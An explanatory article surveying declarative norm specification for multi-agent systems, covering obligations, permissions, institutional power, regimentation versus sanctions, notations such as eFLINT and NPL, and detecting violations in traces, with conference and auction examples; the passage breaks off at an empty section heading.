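# Declarative norms for software agents, and what happens when the norms can change at runtime

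## What is a norm for a software agent, and why keep it outside the program?

A norm for software agents is a rule about what they must, must not or may do, or about what their acts count as. Computer scientists borrowed the idea from law, philosophy and sociology, mostly from the early 1990s on, when they began to connect programs by different authors and needed to stop those programs from obstructing one another. A designer can build such a rule into each agent's program. In a declarative specification, the designer instead writes the rule as data, apart from the code that carries out the agents' actions, and a separate interpreter reads it while the system runs.

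### Agents and open systems

An agent is a program with some freedom to decide what it does next, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Several agents that interact make up a multi-agent system. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) mentions one that reconciles motor insurance claims across borders, where the agents represent national insurers. That system is closed because the insurers are business partners. An open system lets any agent that can connect to it join and leave, whoever built it. Its designer must allow for agents with unusual decision procedures, malicious or whimsical aims, or bugs, and cannot look inside them to repair them. But the designer does control the agents' surroundings: which messages get through, which actions take effect, and what follows from them.

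Agents that run on large language models give a further reason to keep rules outside the program. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast them with older knowledge-based systems, in which a developer could add a fact or an if-then rule to an explicit store and trace each reasoning step that used it. A language model has no such store. A statement in the prompt lasts for the session, and retraining the model to make it permanent is slow and costly. A rule that has to hold for every such agent, and that may change next week, therefore needs to be kept outside the model's weights. Bădică and colleagues call the older systems brittle because they failed on any question that their rules did not cover.

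### Duties, permissions and powers

At a conference that receives papers through a website, authors, reviewers and the programme chair may each have an agent acting for them. A reviewer's duty to deliver a review by Friday is an obligation. A ban on papers longer than 15 pages is a prohibition. An author's freedom to post a draft elsewhere is a permission.

Logicians can define each of the three in terms of the others. With O for obligatory, F for forbidden, P for permitted and α for an action, Derakhshan and colleagues write

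Oα ⇔ F¬α ⇔ ¬P¬α

so that a duty to review a paper is the same thing as a ban on not reviewing it, and the same as having no permission to leave it unreviewed. What does not follow from Oα is α. The review may be due and never arrive. For this reason Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe norms as soft constraints: a system that uses them needs some account of what happens after a breach, which an ordinary program constraint does not. They add that permissions hardly fit the mould of a constraint at all, since a permission rules nothing out.

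Institutional power is the capacity to create or end duties, permissions or roles by an act that has this effect under the rules. The chair has the power to accept a paper, but a reviewer does not, so a reviewer who writes "accepted" in an email to the author does not change the paper's status. Someone can also have the power to do something without being permitted to do it. In the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), Balke and colleagues give the example of a priest whose church does not permit him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, the couple are married, but he may face a reprimand. If he is ill in bed, he still has the power to marry them but is physically unable to use it.

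Most software treats permission to do something and the power to do it as the same thing. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich give the example of the database command that grants a user a privilege in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*. Treating the two as the same is convenient until someone needs to describe an act that was improper but valid, such as a chair's acceptance of a paper after the deadline for decisions. The distinction matters a good deal once norms can change, because changing a norm is itself an exercise of power.

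Duties, bans and permissions regulate conduct that could take place without them, whereas constitutive norms define what an act or object counts as. The philosopher John Searle gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid. When a file arrives on the conference server at 23:58, its arrival is a brute fact, but its status as a submission is an institutional fact, which holds only under the conference's rules. Derakhshan and colleagues observe that nobody can violate a constitutive norm, since someone who ignores the bidding procedure has not made a bid.

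Even the page limit depends on a rule of this kind, to determine whether a list of references counts as pages. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2006) makes the general point with data protection, where a norm about "personal data" can't be applied in a computer system until someone specifies which records count as personal data there.

### One page limit, written two ways

In the first version the limit is a test inside the upload function, the piece of code that runs when someone sends a file:

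`if page_count(file) > 15: refuse(file)`

In the second version the upload function contains no number. It reports the page count to a separate component, the normative framework, which stores the norms, watches events, detects violations and applies consequences. One of the stored norms would run, in plain English, "an author must not submit a paper of more than 15 pages". (Machine-readable notations are stricter than that.)

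Suppose the chair wants to allow 16 pages instead of 15. In the first version, a programmer edits the line, tests it and installs a new release. This is easy if the limit appears in only one place, but the same 15 may also be in the web form, in the script that formats the proceedings, and in every author's agent that checks the length before sending. The conference cannot access the authors' agents. In the second version, the chair changes one stored value. The framework applies it to the next upload, and any agent that looks up the limit gets the new figure. An agent that carries its own copy of the limit will still use the old one.

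Storing the rule as a norm also lets more agents and people read it. An author's agent normally cannot inspect code on the conference's server, so it discovers the limit by exceeding it. A stored norm can be published, so the agent can take it into account before the author starts writing. A chair who does not program can also check the norm when it is written as a sentence, but could hardly check the function.

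The first version can't charge a fee for exceeding the limit, because it never accepts a 16-page paper. A programmer could add a branch that accepts the paper and bills the author, but then the fee would be hard-coded along with the limit. With a declarative norm, the fee can be stored as a separate item. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) does this for an existing norm language called NPL. Its extension, NPL(s), represents sanctions explicitly, so that a designer can attach them to different norms and an agent can decide locally which to apply and how. The paper illustrates the design with a laboratory yoghurt plant. This example shows that the separation works in a program, but it doesn't measure the benefit.

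Keeping norms outside the program also has disadvantages. The framework is another program that can contain errors, someone has to connect the word "page" in the norm to a count that the software can compute, and any rule that the notation can't express still has to stay in code. For a small system with one rule that never changes, the test in the upload function is probably better.

### Blocking a breach, or letting it happen and reacting

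Where the rule is stored is one choice. What happens to a 16-page paper is another, and the two are independent.

| | The system refuses the paper | The system accepts the paper and reacts |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit inside the upload function** | The function returns an error | The function accepts the file and adds a fee written into the code |
| **Limit as a separate norm** | The framework looks up the limit and blocks the upload | The framework looks up the limit, records a violation and charges the stored fee |

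Refusing the paper is regimentation, which makes the violation impossible. Accepting the paper and attaching a consequence is enforcement by sanction. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with first drawing this distinction in the field, and remarks that a constraint an agent cannot violate looks more like a law of physics than a norm. Some definitions would therefore exclude regimented rules. In practice designers mix the two, and it is convenient to call both norms.

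A system can regiment a norm by building it into the agent's own decision-making or by controlling the agent from outside, where it ignores a forbidden action or undoes its effects. Alechina, Dastani and Logan draw this distinction in a survey for the special issue on normative multi-agent systems that Villata (2018) edited. Only outside control is possible in an open system, because its designer does not write the agents. Sanctions also require the system to be able to observe the breach. A conference, for example, can count a paper's pages much more easily than it can tell whether a reviewer read them.

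Blocking works for prohibitions but poorly for obligations. The server can reject a paper that is too long, but it can't make a reviewer write a review. Derakhshan and colleagues note that even an agent with only one available action may fail to perform it. For most obligations, therefore, a designer can only use sanctions or rewards.

Where both methods are available, a designer may still have reasons to leave a violation possible. One is that prevention can be too burdensome. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that rules out damaged deliveries by having the courier wait until the addressee has opened the parcel and confirmed its contents, which slows every delivery to prevent a few bad ones. Another reason is that norms can conflict. If the conference also requires a statement on research ethics, and the statement pushes a paper to 16 pages, its author can satisfy only one of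 the two rules, and the designer may prefer to let the author choose. Finally, some breaches do no harm once somebody has paid for them. Derakhshan and colleagues cite library fines, which can leave the library better off than if the borrower had returned an unwanted book on time. A fee that covers the cost of an extra page is also a compensating sanction, while barring the author from next year's conference would be a deterrent.

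Enforcement by sanction calls for further norms. Grossi and colleagues distinguish the substantive norm (at most 15 pages) from a check norm (somebody must count the pages) and a reaction norm (whoever finds a breach must charge the fee). They put this in a formula. If S is the set of norms to be implemented and Regiment(S) the part of it that the system makes unbreakable, then

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

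Implementing a set of norms means removing those that the system makes impossible to violate, and adding checks and reactions for the rest. If the system blocks every violation, nothing remains to enforce. Otherwise the result is a new set of norms, which also needs implementing because a referee can neglect a duty as easily as a player can. The regress stops where the system carries out checks and reactions automatically, or where nobody punishes failures any more.

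Grossi and colleagues used chess as an illustration. A chess program can make it impossible to move a rook diagonally. A program with an infallible automatic referee instead allows the illegal move and penalises it every time, so a player may make one on purpose to distract an opponent. In a live tournament, the referee may miss the move, a committee oversees the referee, and a player's record of honesty begins to matter. The three games differ even though the rules of chess are the same in each. Grossi and colleagues thought one level of enforcement was enough for electronic systems because they assumed that the designer also programs the referee. They conceded that this would no longer hold if such systems began to hire outside agents to enforce the rules.

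### Where the idea came from

The earliest of these proposals assumed that every agent would obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered mobile robots that different people program and that share one building. A single programmer for all of them was unrealistic, and negotiating at every near-collision would overload the robots, so they proposed social laws, such as keeping to the right, which every programmer obeys and can rely on others to obey. One law sends all robots along a fixed snaking path through an n × n grid. It guarantees that no two collide and that each reaches any goal within a number of steps proportional to n², though a robot may have to travel that far to reach a neighbouring square. A second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, uses one-way lanes with priority rules at junctions and lets each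 robot plan a route close to the best one. Robots could join or leave without anyone reprogramming the rest, but the law itself was fixed at design time. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that obeying some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer.

Jones and Sergot came to the subject from legal theory. In 1993, in a passage that *Normative Systems* quotes, they held that law and computer systems are the same kind of thing at the right level of abstraction. In 1996 they published a formal logic of institutional power built on the "counts as" relation. A group at Spain's artificial intelligence research institute in Barcelona used the same ideas to develop electronic institutions, which are software environments with explicit rules for the agents inside them. Their AMELI platform pairs every visiting agent with a "governor", a program that lets only permitted actions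 through. Grossi and colleagues call this a clear and protected environment, but not a very flexible one, because the designer has to know every possible action beforehand.

Norms that agents can change are part of the field's definition. After a symposium in 2005, Boella and colleagues defined a normative multi-agent system as one whose agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and whose normative systems specify "how and in which extent the agents can modify the norms". An earlier definition by Jones and José Carmo had allowed for violations, but Boella and colleagues rejected it partly because it gave the agents no control over the set of norms. In *Normative Systems in Computer Science*, Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009) made it a guideline for the field that designers should explain why and how their norms can change at runtime, that is, while the system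 is running.

### Flexibility, predictability and auditability

Flexibility is how easily people or agents can change the norms. For the page limit, one can ask how many programs someone has to alter, whether the system must stop during the change, and how soon the participants act on the new limit. The last question is easy to forget, but if no author's agent looks up the stored limit, the chair can change it without affecting anyone's behavior.

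Predictability is how well people and agents can foresee what the norms will lead to. An author wants to know what will happen to a 16-page paper. A chair wants to know how a shorter limit would affect the conference, since authors might edit better or just use smaller type. If the limit is regimented, the author knows exactly what will happen, but the chair still knows almost nothing about the effect on the conference. Noriega and colleagues see this kind of foresight as much of the point of regulations, which let agents make "reasonable and stable calculations about behaviour". The snaking traffic law gives robots full predictability but makes them waste a lot of movement.

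Auditability is how well one can show afterwards which norm applied and why. It requires a record of what happened, the wording of the norm at the time, and the steps that led from these to the outcome. Declarative norms make auditability easier to achieve but do not guarantee it. If the chair overwrites the file of norms at each change, past decisions are harder to audit than they would be with a conventional program whose old versions the conference has kept.

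Suppose that an hour before the deadline, the chair raises the page limit to 16. With a stored norm, the change takes seconds. But authors who spent the afternoon cutting a page have been misled about the limit, and if the system keeps only the current one, nobody can tell the next morning whether a 16-page paper that arrived at noon broke the limit then in force.

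## How is a norm written so that a machine can read it?

Most notations for norms share a few parts. A norm has a label by which people and programs refer to it, a condition that brings it into play, an obligation or prohibition on some state of affairs, and usually a deadline. Three rules of the conference system look like this, with O for an obligation and F for a prohibition:

```
page_limit:   author(A,P) & submissions_open -> F(A, pages(P) > 15)   until submissions_close
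review_due:   assigned(R,P)                  -> O(R, uploaded(R,P))   by reviews_close
min_reviews:  submitted(P) & chair(C)        -> O(C, reviews(P) >= 3) by decision(P)
```

The capital letters are variables: A stands for any author, P for any paper, R for any reviewer and C for whoever is chair. `page_limit` means that while submissions are open, an author must not have a paper longer than 15 pages on the server. `review_due` means that a reviewer must upload a review of each assigned paper before reviewing closes. `min_reviews` means that the chair must obtain at least three reviews of every submitted paper before deciding on it, so its deadline is an event rather than a date. A reviewer breaks `review_due` by not uploading a review before the deadline. An author breaks `page_limit` as soon as the long paper is on the server, and the deadline only marks the end of the ban.

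All three norms concern states. A designer could instead forbid the act of submitting a long paper. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, illustrate the difference with two norms for a smoker called Tom. One forbids him to smoke, and the other forbids him to bring about a state in which the air is polluted. A ban on a state covers more, since it also applies to an author who submits 14 pages and later replaces the file with one of 17. With a ban on an act, the author knows exactly what to avoid, and the system has a definite moment at which to check. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that each existing design framework they surveyed worked with either states or acts, and they knew of none that allowed both.

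### From the general rule to paper 547

As written, `review_due` obliges nobody in particular. It is a norm scheme, a general conditional norm with variables where the names should go. When the chair assigns paper 547 to a reviewer called Ines, the condition matches with R = ines and P = 547. Putting these values into the rest of the scheme gives a norm instance:

`O(ines, uploaded(ines,547)) by reviews_close`

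This is a duty that Ines can fulfil or neglect. If the chair also assigns the paper to Tomas and Wen, the scheme produces an instance for each of them, and `min_reviews` produces one for the chair. If Wen never delivers a review, she has broken `review_due`, and the chair, who has only two reviews, must find another reviewer or break `min_reviews`.

The designer also has to decide how long an instance lasts. Ines may discover that she once supervised the author, so that the chair has to take the paper away from her. NPL, the norm language behind the yoghurt-plant example, has a slot for this. In the syntax that moise-lang, the project that maintains NPL, documents, an obligation lists who must act, while what condition lasts, what they must achieve, and by when:

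```
norm review_due : assigned(R,P)
  -> obligation(R, assigned(R,P), uploaded(R,P), reviews_close).
```

Once `assigned(ines,547)` stops being true, her duty lapses, and she has neither fulfilled nor broken it. *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2010) defined an earlier version of NPL that had no separate slot for this condition, so the condition that created a duty also had to stay true for the duty to continue. That version counted two obligations as the same if they had the same agent, reason and goal, even if their deadlines differed. Without a convention like this, Ines might owe the same review twice because its deadline had changed.

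### An auction in eFLINT

The conditional form can express duties and bans, but not institutional power or what an act counts as. eFLINT, a language from the University of Amsterdam, can express both. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) introduces the language through an auction at which David, the auctioneer, offers a watch to Alice, Bob and Chloe.

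An eFLINT text declares types of fact, such as who is a bidder, which object is on display, and what its minimum price is (100 for the watch). Acts change the facts. David puts an object on display with `start-bidding`. A bidder adds a bid with `place-bid`, and has permission to do so only if the object is on display and the price is higher than every earlier bid on it. David then performs `end-bidding`, which removes the object and its bids and gives the highest bidder a duty to pay. This act is an exercise of institutional power because it creates a duty for somebody else. eFLINT needs no special construct for power, because a designer can list new duties among the effects of an act.

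Every duty in eFLINT has a holder and a claimant. This idea comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who in 1913 analysed legal relations in pairs, with one person's duty always matching another person's claim. Bob holds the duty to pay, and David is the claimant. At the conference, a designer would have to decide whether Ines owes her review to the chair or to the authors. The conditional form doesn't specify this.

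The payment duty specifies no date. Bob breaks it when the fact `undue-payment-delay` becomes true, and a person or another program has to report that fact because eFLINT has no built-in clock. The duty also doesn't specify the state that would satisfy it, unlike Ines's norm, which specifies `uploaded(ines,547)`. The payment duty lasts until an act or event terminates it. The auction example stops before Bob pays and includes no act of payment, so anyone running the auction for real would have to add one.

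Bidders at an auction raise their hands. In eFLINT, `raise-hand` is a physical act, and the designer declares that it "syncs with" `place-bid`, so that raising a hand counts as placing a bid. The link runs in one direction only. A designer could let a telephone call count as a bid too, and such a bid would not imply that anyone had raised a hand. The same declaration fixes the price:

price = minimum price + increment × number of earlier bids on the object

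In the example script, Alice, Bob, Alice, Chloe and Bob raise their hands in that order, and David ends the bidding.

| Bidder | Earlier bids | Price if the increment is 20 | Price if the increment is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob | 1 | 120 | 110 |
| Alice | 2 | 140 | 120 |
| Chloe | 3 | 160 | 130 |
| Bob | 4 | 180 | 140 |

van Binsbergen and colleagues write in their prose that Bob must pay 140, with increments of 10. But their script sets the increment to 20, so Bob owes 100 + 4 × 20 = 180. The script even ends with a test, which succeeds, because it asks whether Bob owes 100 plus four times the increment, whatever the increment may be. A test for the number 140 would have exposed the slip.

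In eFLINT, an act without permission still takes effect. Suppose the highest bid is 140 and Chloe uses `place-bid` to offer 110. The interpreter reports a violation but still records her bid. Similarly, when a priest marries a couple against his church's rules, the marriage is still valid. The language has worked this way since its third version, because its designers wanted to separate permission from power.

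The default that covers the priest's case would also apply if Alice used `end-bidding`. The interpreter would report a violation but still create the duty to pay David, even though most people would say that a bidder has no power to close a sale. To make Alice's act void, a designer has to attach a condition to its effects. The declaration of `raise-hand` has such a condition, so a spectator who raises a hand places no bid.

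eFLINT also handles both states and acts, the combination that Alechina and colleagues could not find in 2013. A duty can be in breach because of the state of the world, and an act can be a violation in itself. It is in practical use as well. The company Abykys uses it to govern data sharing on a platform in a Dutch government programme, where the rules ran to 1,543 lines in April 2026.

### What other notations can and cannot express

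The event calculus is a logical language for working out what is true at each moment from a list of events. A fluent is a statement whose truth changes over time. An event starts or ends a period during which the fluent holds, and in between it simply persists. Artikis and Pitt, in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, write the rules of a committee vote this way, with power, permission and obligation as separate fluents. The chair's position on closing a ballot comes to this:

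- C has the power to close the ballot on motion M at time T if C is chair and voting on M is under way.
- C has permission to close it at time T if C is chair, voting on M began at time T′, and T > T′ + 10.

If the chair closes the ballot after five time units, the closure takes effect, but the chair is liable to a sanction. Under Robert's Rules of Order, the committee manual on which the example is based, the sanction leads to a penalty only if somebody objects. In a sample run, the motion passes by two votes to one, so the chair is obliged to declare it carried. The chair instead declares it lost and incurs a sanction.

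Deadlines fit this notation less well. An agent that looks up its obligation fluents learns that it must act, but may not learn by when, because the deadline can be in the separate part of the rules that defines the violation. García-Camino and colleagues point out that a designer would have to show the agent that part too.

Artikis and Pitt use a related language, C+, for agents that take turns with a shared resource. In their example, the chair has the power to give the floor to anyone who has asked for it, but has permission to give it only to the best candidate. A C+ text defines every state the system can be in and every step between states. This suits a model checker, a program that searches the possible runs for one that breaks a stated requirement. The event calculus is more convenient for following what actually happens, particularly when nobody knows in advance which agents or objects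 will be involved.

Another approach is to translate norms into an answer set program, a logic program whose solutions are sets of facts that can all hold together under its rules. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007) valued this approach because it can reason about several possible worlds when information is incomplete. *InstAL*, by Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, describes a norm language that is translated in this way, and eFLINT now has a version that does the same. With that version, a designer can search for a sequence of events in which everyone's actions are permitted but someone still breaks a duty.

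InstAL can express permission, power and violation, but querying a finished specification required a separate language, which Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues added in *InstQL* (2010). Alechina and colleagues note that InstAL also has few ready-made social concepts, so a designer who wants groups or organisational goals must build them. Answer set programs do not automatically distinguish power from permission, and Sileno and colleagues wrote one specifically to do so.

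García-Camino and colleagues wrote a rule language for electronic institutions such as those that run on AMELI. It gives the designer more control over what the normative words mean. Each rule has conditions on its left side and facts to add or delete on its right. An agent's message starts as an attempt, and one rule makes it valid if it is permitted and not prohibited. Another rule discards a forbidden message and takes 10% of the sender's credit. If a message is both obligatory and forbidden, the designer can give either norm priority or raise an exception. Limits on values are also stored as facts. In one example, a buyer must pay at least 1,200 before time 20, and a further rule could move that deadline while the system runs. The language only runs forwards, from events to their consequences, so it cannot work out which events would lead to a desired state. García-Camino and colleagues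 left institutional power for later work.

With an organisation language, the designer doesn't have to write every norm separately. In Moise, the designer can state that a classroom has one professor, whereas a pure norm language would need a ban on two agents playing that role in the same classroom. In Hübner and colleagues' example of a team writing a paper, the work is divided into missions, which are bundles of goals. Any agent that takes the role of writer must commit to the writing mission within one day. One to five agents may share that mission, while exactly one agent must look after the references.

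A translator turns all this into NPL, which in 2010 allowed a norm only two consequences, an obligation or a failure. Hübner and colleagues show how to express a six-page limit with either one. A longer submission can fail, or it can oblige the chair to decide whether to accept it. The obligation ensures that the chair is responsible for the case, but it doesn't mark the author as having broken a rule. Current NPL can attach sanctions to norms, though its interpreter produces only a fact, such as that Bob has incurred a fine of 100. An agent or another part of the system has to collect the money.

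Norms can also be written as commitments between agents. García-Camino and colleagues discuss one such language, by Fornara and colleagues, in which an auctioneer is committed not to call a price below the agreed reserve. An agent may do anything it has no commitment against. OCeAN, a framework in Alechina and colleagues' survey, adds explicit institutional powers.

| Notation | How it expresses a prohibition | An act that no norm mentions | Institutional power |
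|---|---|---|---|
| eFLINT | Missing permission | Allowed if physical, a violation if institutional | Effects of an act |
| Event calculus, as in Artikis and Pitt | Missing permission | Forbidden | Separate fluent |
| InstAL | Missing permission | Forbidden | Own construct |
| Rules of García-Camino and colleagues | Stored fact | Not accepted | Absent |
| NPL in 2010 | Failure, or a duty on someone else | Allowed | Absent |
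| Commitments | Commitment not to act | Allowed | Explicit in OCeAN |

The third column matters most in an open system. If the conference's norms never mention video attachments, an author may send one under NPL but not under the event calculus rules. García-Camino and colleagues object to treating permission as the absence of a commitment, because it allows unforeseen and possibly risky acts. They think it would be safer to permit a list of harmless acts and forbid the rest. The same objection applies to NPL as it stood in 2010. But a complete list of permitted acts made AMELI inflexible, so the better default depends on how much harm an unforeseen act could do. The table supports the conclusion of Alechina and colleagues that there is no "one-size-fits-all" formalism.

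### Interpretation and qualification

Whatever the notation, people still have to decide what a rule means and when it applies. Interpretation turns the source text, such as a law or a conference's call for papers, into formal norms. Qualification determines what a real event or object counts as under those norms. Van Binsbergen and colleagues use both terms in their legal sense. They call the remaining step assessment, in which a machine can compare the case with the norms. Interpretation and qualification require legal judgement, and people may dispute the results in court.

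eFLINT began as a back end for FLINT, a notation in which legal experts fill in frames with phrases from the source text. One frame covers the act of assisting at a valid marriage. It records who may perform the act and what the act brings about, and a program can translate it directly into eFLINT. The resulting code runs, but it contains a single true-or-false fact called "valid marriage". After the first wedding, the system knows that there is a valid marriage and has no way to record whose it is. A human reader would never need to be told that each couple has its own. A programmer has to add it, by storing one such fact per couple or by running a separate copy of the system for each case.

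Other gaps are deliberate. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, refers to "undue delay" without giving a number of days, because a reasonable delay varies with the circumstances. In one experiment, van Binsbergen's group formalised parts of the GDPR and then added a medical consortium's data-sharing agreement, which made the general provisions specific enough to apply there. The formal version of the law did not change, so others could reuse it with different details.

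Qualification is just as hard to avoid. Alechina and colleagues ask whether an email counts as placing an order, as a signed form does. Suppose the conference server fails ten minutes before reviewing closes, and Ines emails her review of paper 547 to the chair. The brute fact is a message in the chair's inbox. As the norm stands, `uploaded(ines,547)` is false and she is in breach. The chair could add a rule that an emailed review counts as an upload, but then somebody has to decide whether two lines reading "good paper, accept" count as a review. A 200-word minimum would be easy to check, but reviewers could easily meet it with padding.

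Organisations that share a system also have to agree on whose interpretation of the norms applies. eFLINT allows rival interpretations to be kept in separate files that extend a common base, which at least shows where the parties differ. Software can also help with the drafting. In the current FLINT editor, a language-processing program proposes frames from a legal text, a legal expert corrects them, and a programmer completes the code. van Binsbergen and colleagues plan to try generative AI for this. They concede that eFLINT is not yet user-friendly enough for lawyers without software training, so the person best able to judge an interpretation may be unable to read the version that the machine applies.

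## How does a running system work out which norms apply and which are broken?

Each time an agent acts, an interpreter generally updates the facts, finds the norms whose conditions now hold, checks for violations and applies the consequences. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues defined a programming language small enough to follow by hand. Their example is a train station where passengers ought to buy a ticket before going on to the platform.

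### A passenger without a ticket

A program in this language lists the initial brute facts, the effects of each action, and two sets of rules. Counts-as rules derive violations from brute facts. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary violation, `viol1`, and being on the train without one counts as a special violation, `viol⊥`. Sanction rules derive brute facts from violations. For example, `viol1` results in a fine of 10 euros.

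When the passenger acts, the interpreter first checks that the action is possible and works out the new brute facts. It then applies the counts-as rules until they add nothing more. If the result contains `viol⊥`, the interpreter refuses the action, much as a ticket gate would. Otherwise it applies the sanction rules and adds their results to the brute facts. A passenger who starts outside the station with no ticket might have this journey:

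| Action | Brute facts that would result | Violation | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | On the platform, no ticket | `viol1` | Adds the fine |
| Board | On the train, no ticket, fined | `viol⊥` | Refuses the action |
| Buy a ticket | On the platform, ticket, fined | None | Accepts the action |
| Board | On the train, ticket, fined | None | Accepts the action |

The interpreter recomputes the violations after every action. Once the passenger has a ticket, `viol1` disappears, but the fine stays because it is now a brute fact. The fine is recorded only as present or absent, so a second offence of the same kind would add nothing. A designer who wants repeat offenders to pay twice has to add a counter.

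If the counts-as rules in this language imply both a statement and its opposite, the interpreter treats the result as containing `viol⊥` and refuses the action. A drafting mistake could therefore keep everyone off the platform, including passengers with tickets.

At the station, a violation depends only on the current facts. Ines's duty to review paper 547 also depends on the past, because the chair must have assigned her the paper and she must not have uploaded a review since. For norms like this, the interpreter has to keep the instance of the norm it created when the chair assigned the paper. If Ines uploads her review, the interpreter marks the duty as fulfilled and drops it. If reviewing closes first, the interpreter records a violation, and a sanction rule may then add a new fact, such as a mark against her on next year's reviewer list.

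### Finding a violation in a trace

A trace is a finite recorded sequence of states, s₁ to sₘ. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021), Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues define when a trace violates a norm that has a condition C, a deadline D, and a state that is either prohibited (P) or obligatory (O).

- A trace violates a prohibition if there are positions i ≤ j such that C is true at sᵢ, P is true at sⱼ, and D is not true at any sₖ with i < k < j.
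- A trace violates an obligation if there are positions i ≤ j such that C is true at sᵢ, D is true at sⱼ, and O is not true at any sₖ with i ≤ k ≤ j.

(Their formal definition of a violated obligation has D at sₘ, the end of the trace. This appears to be a misprint, since they use position j when they restate it.)

In this trace, an author breaks the page limit by replacing a short file with a long one:

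| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Submissions** | Open | Open | Open | Close |
| **File on the server** | None | 14 pages | 17 pages | 17 pages |

The condition holds at s₁, the prohibited state holds at s₃, and submissions do not close in between, so i = 1 and j = 3. In the next trace, Ines breaks her duty:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Author submits paper 547 | Chair assigns it to Ines | Chair sends a reminder | Reviewing closes | Ines uploads her review |

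Here i = 2 and j = 4, and the server has no review at s₂, s₃ or s₄. The upload at s₅ does not undo the violation, though a designer could set a smaller sanction for a late review than for a missing one.

Checking a trace for a violation takes time proportional to the trace's length. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives an algorithm that reads each state once and stores a single true-or-false flag. For an obligation, the algorithm raises the flag when the condition becomes true. While the flag is up, it checks each state, lowering the flag if the agent has met the obligation and reporting a violation if the deadline arrives first. The algorithm needs nothing else from the past, so a running system can update the flag after each event without rereading the log. The system needs one flag for each instance, so a conference with 600 papers and three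 reviewers per paper would need 1,800 flags for `review_due`, which take up very little memory.

The two papers give different results when a 17-page file arrives in the same state in which submissions close. Under Dell'Anna and colleagues' definition, the file violates the prohibition, because only an earlier deadline would have ended it. Under the 2014 algorithm, there is no violation, because the deadline takes effect at once. Authors do submit at the last moment, so a designer should find out which convention an interpreter follows.

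Whether a norm is written as a prohibition or an obligation can also affect when the system detects a violation. Alechina and colleagues describe a road with a limit of 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. A designer can forbid cars to be at position 2 at 70 or 80 mph, or oblige them to be at position 2 at 60 mph before they reach position 3. The same journeys break both norms, but a speeding car breaks the prohibition at position 2 and the obligation only at position 3, so the sanction comes later under the obligation.

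### What nobody has recorded counts as false

A server can't store a record of every review that doesn't exist, so most interpreters treat a statement as false unless somebody has recorded it or a rule implies it. For example, `uploaded(ines,547)` is false until the server records an upload. This is reasoning by default, which logicians also call negation as failure.

Treating unrecorded facts as false by default has opposite effects on duties and bans. If the server loses the record of Ines's upload, she appears to have broken her duty, but if it loses the record of a 17-page file, its author appears to have kept to the limit. eFLINT partly remedies this by letting a designer declare a type of fact "open". An unrecorded fact of that type is then unknown instead of false, and the interpreter stops and queries the surrounding system when it needs the fact. If uploads were open, the interpreter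 would query the server before it reported a violation by Ines.

Defaults can also cause trouble when the records are complete. Van Binsbergen and colleagues give the example of a rule by which a bidder is ready if that bidder is not ready. Whether we say that a bidder, Alice, is ready or not ready, the answer doesn't fit the rule. If she is not ready, the rule makes her ready. If she is ready, nothing supports this, since the only rule that could make her ready requires that she isn't.

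In another of their examples, a bidder becomes the auctioneer if nobody else is the auctioneer. Suppose Alice, Bob and Chloe are bidders and the post is vacant. Any one of them could fill it and thereby exclude the other two, and the rules give no reason to prefer one. There are at least three ways to interpret such rules:

| Reading | Ready if not ready | Auctioneer if nobody else is |
|---|---|---|
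| **Greedy** | Every bidder is ready | One bidder, but users can't predict which |
| **Stable-model** | No answer | Three answers, one for each bidder |
| **Well-founded** | Unknown for every bidder | Unknown for every bidder |

eFLINT's original interpreter is greedy: where a statement depends on its own falsity, the interpreter makes it true and carries on. This worked for years, because most specifications contain no such cycle and users could usually rewrite the ones that did. The stable-model reading, which the newer version of eFLINT gets from the answer-set solver Clingo, accepts a set of facts only if the rules support every fact in it and no rule is left unsatisfied. The well-founded reading always gives exactly one answer, but marks the doubtful statements as unknown. Van Binsbergen's group is still exploring it.

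The stable-model reading seems best for testing rules before anyone relies on them, since getting zero or three answers reveals a fault. It's less convenient during a live auction, because a fault in the rules about who is auctioneer could leave the system with no answer about anything. Under the well-founded reading, the system would still confirm in that case that Alice, Bob and Chloe are bidders. The greedy reading always produces a decision, but the decision is arbitrary and so hard to predict.

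Contradictions in real rules are harder to spot than "ready if not ready". In one draft rule, a bid sets the minimum price of an object unless some minimum price is lower than or equal to it. A bid that qualifies is equal to the minimum price it sets, so it disqualifies itself. Changing `<=` to `<` removes the contradiction. Logicians call rules stratified if a designer can sort the facts into layers so that no fact depends on the absence of a fact in the same or a higher layer. In stratified rules, no fact can depend on its own absence, and there is always a single answer.

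### How long the reasoning takes

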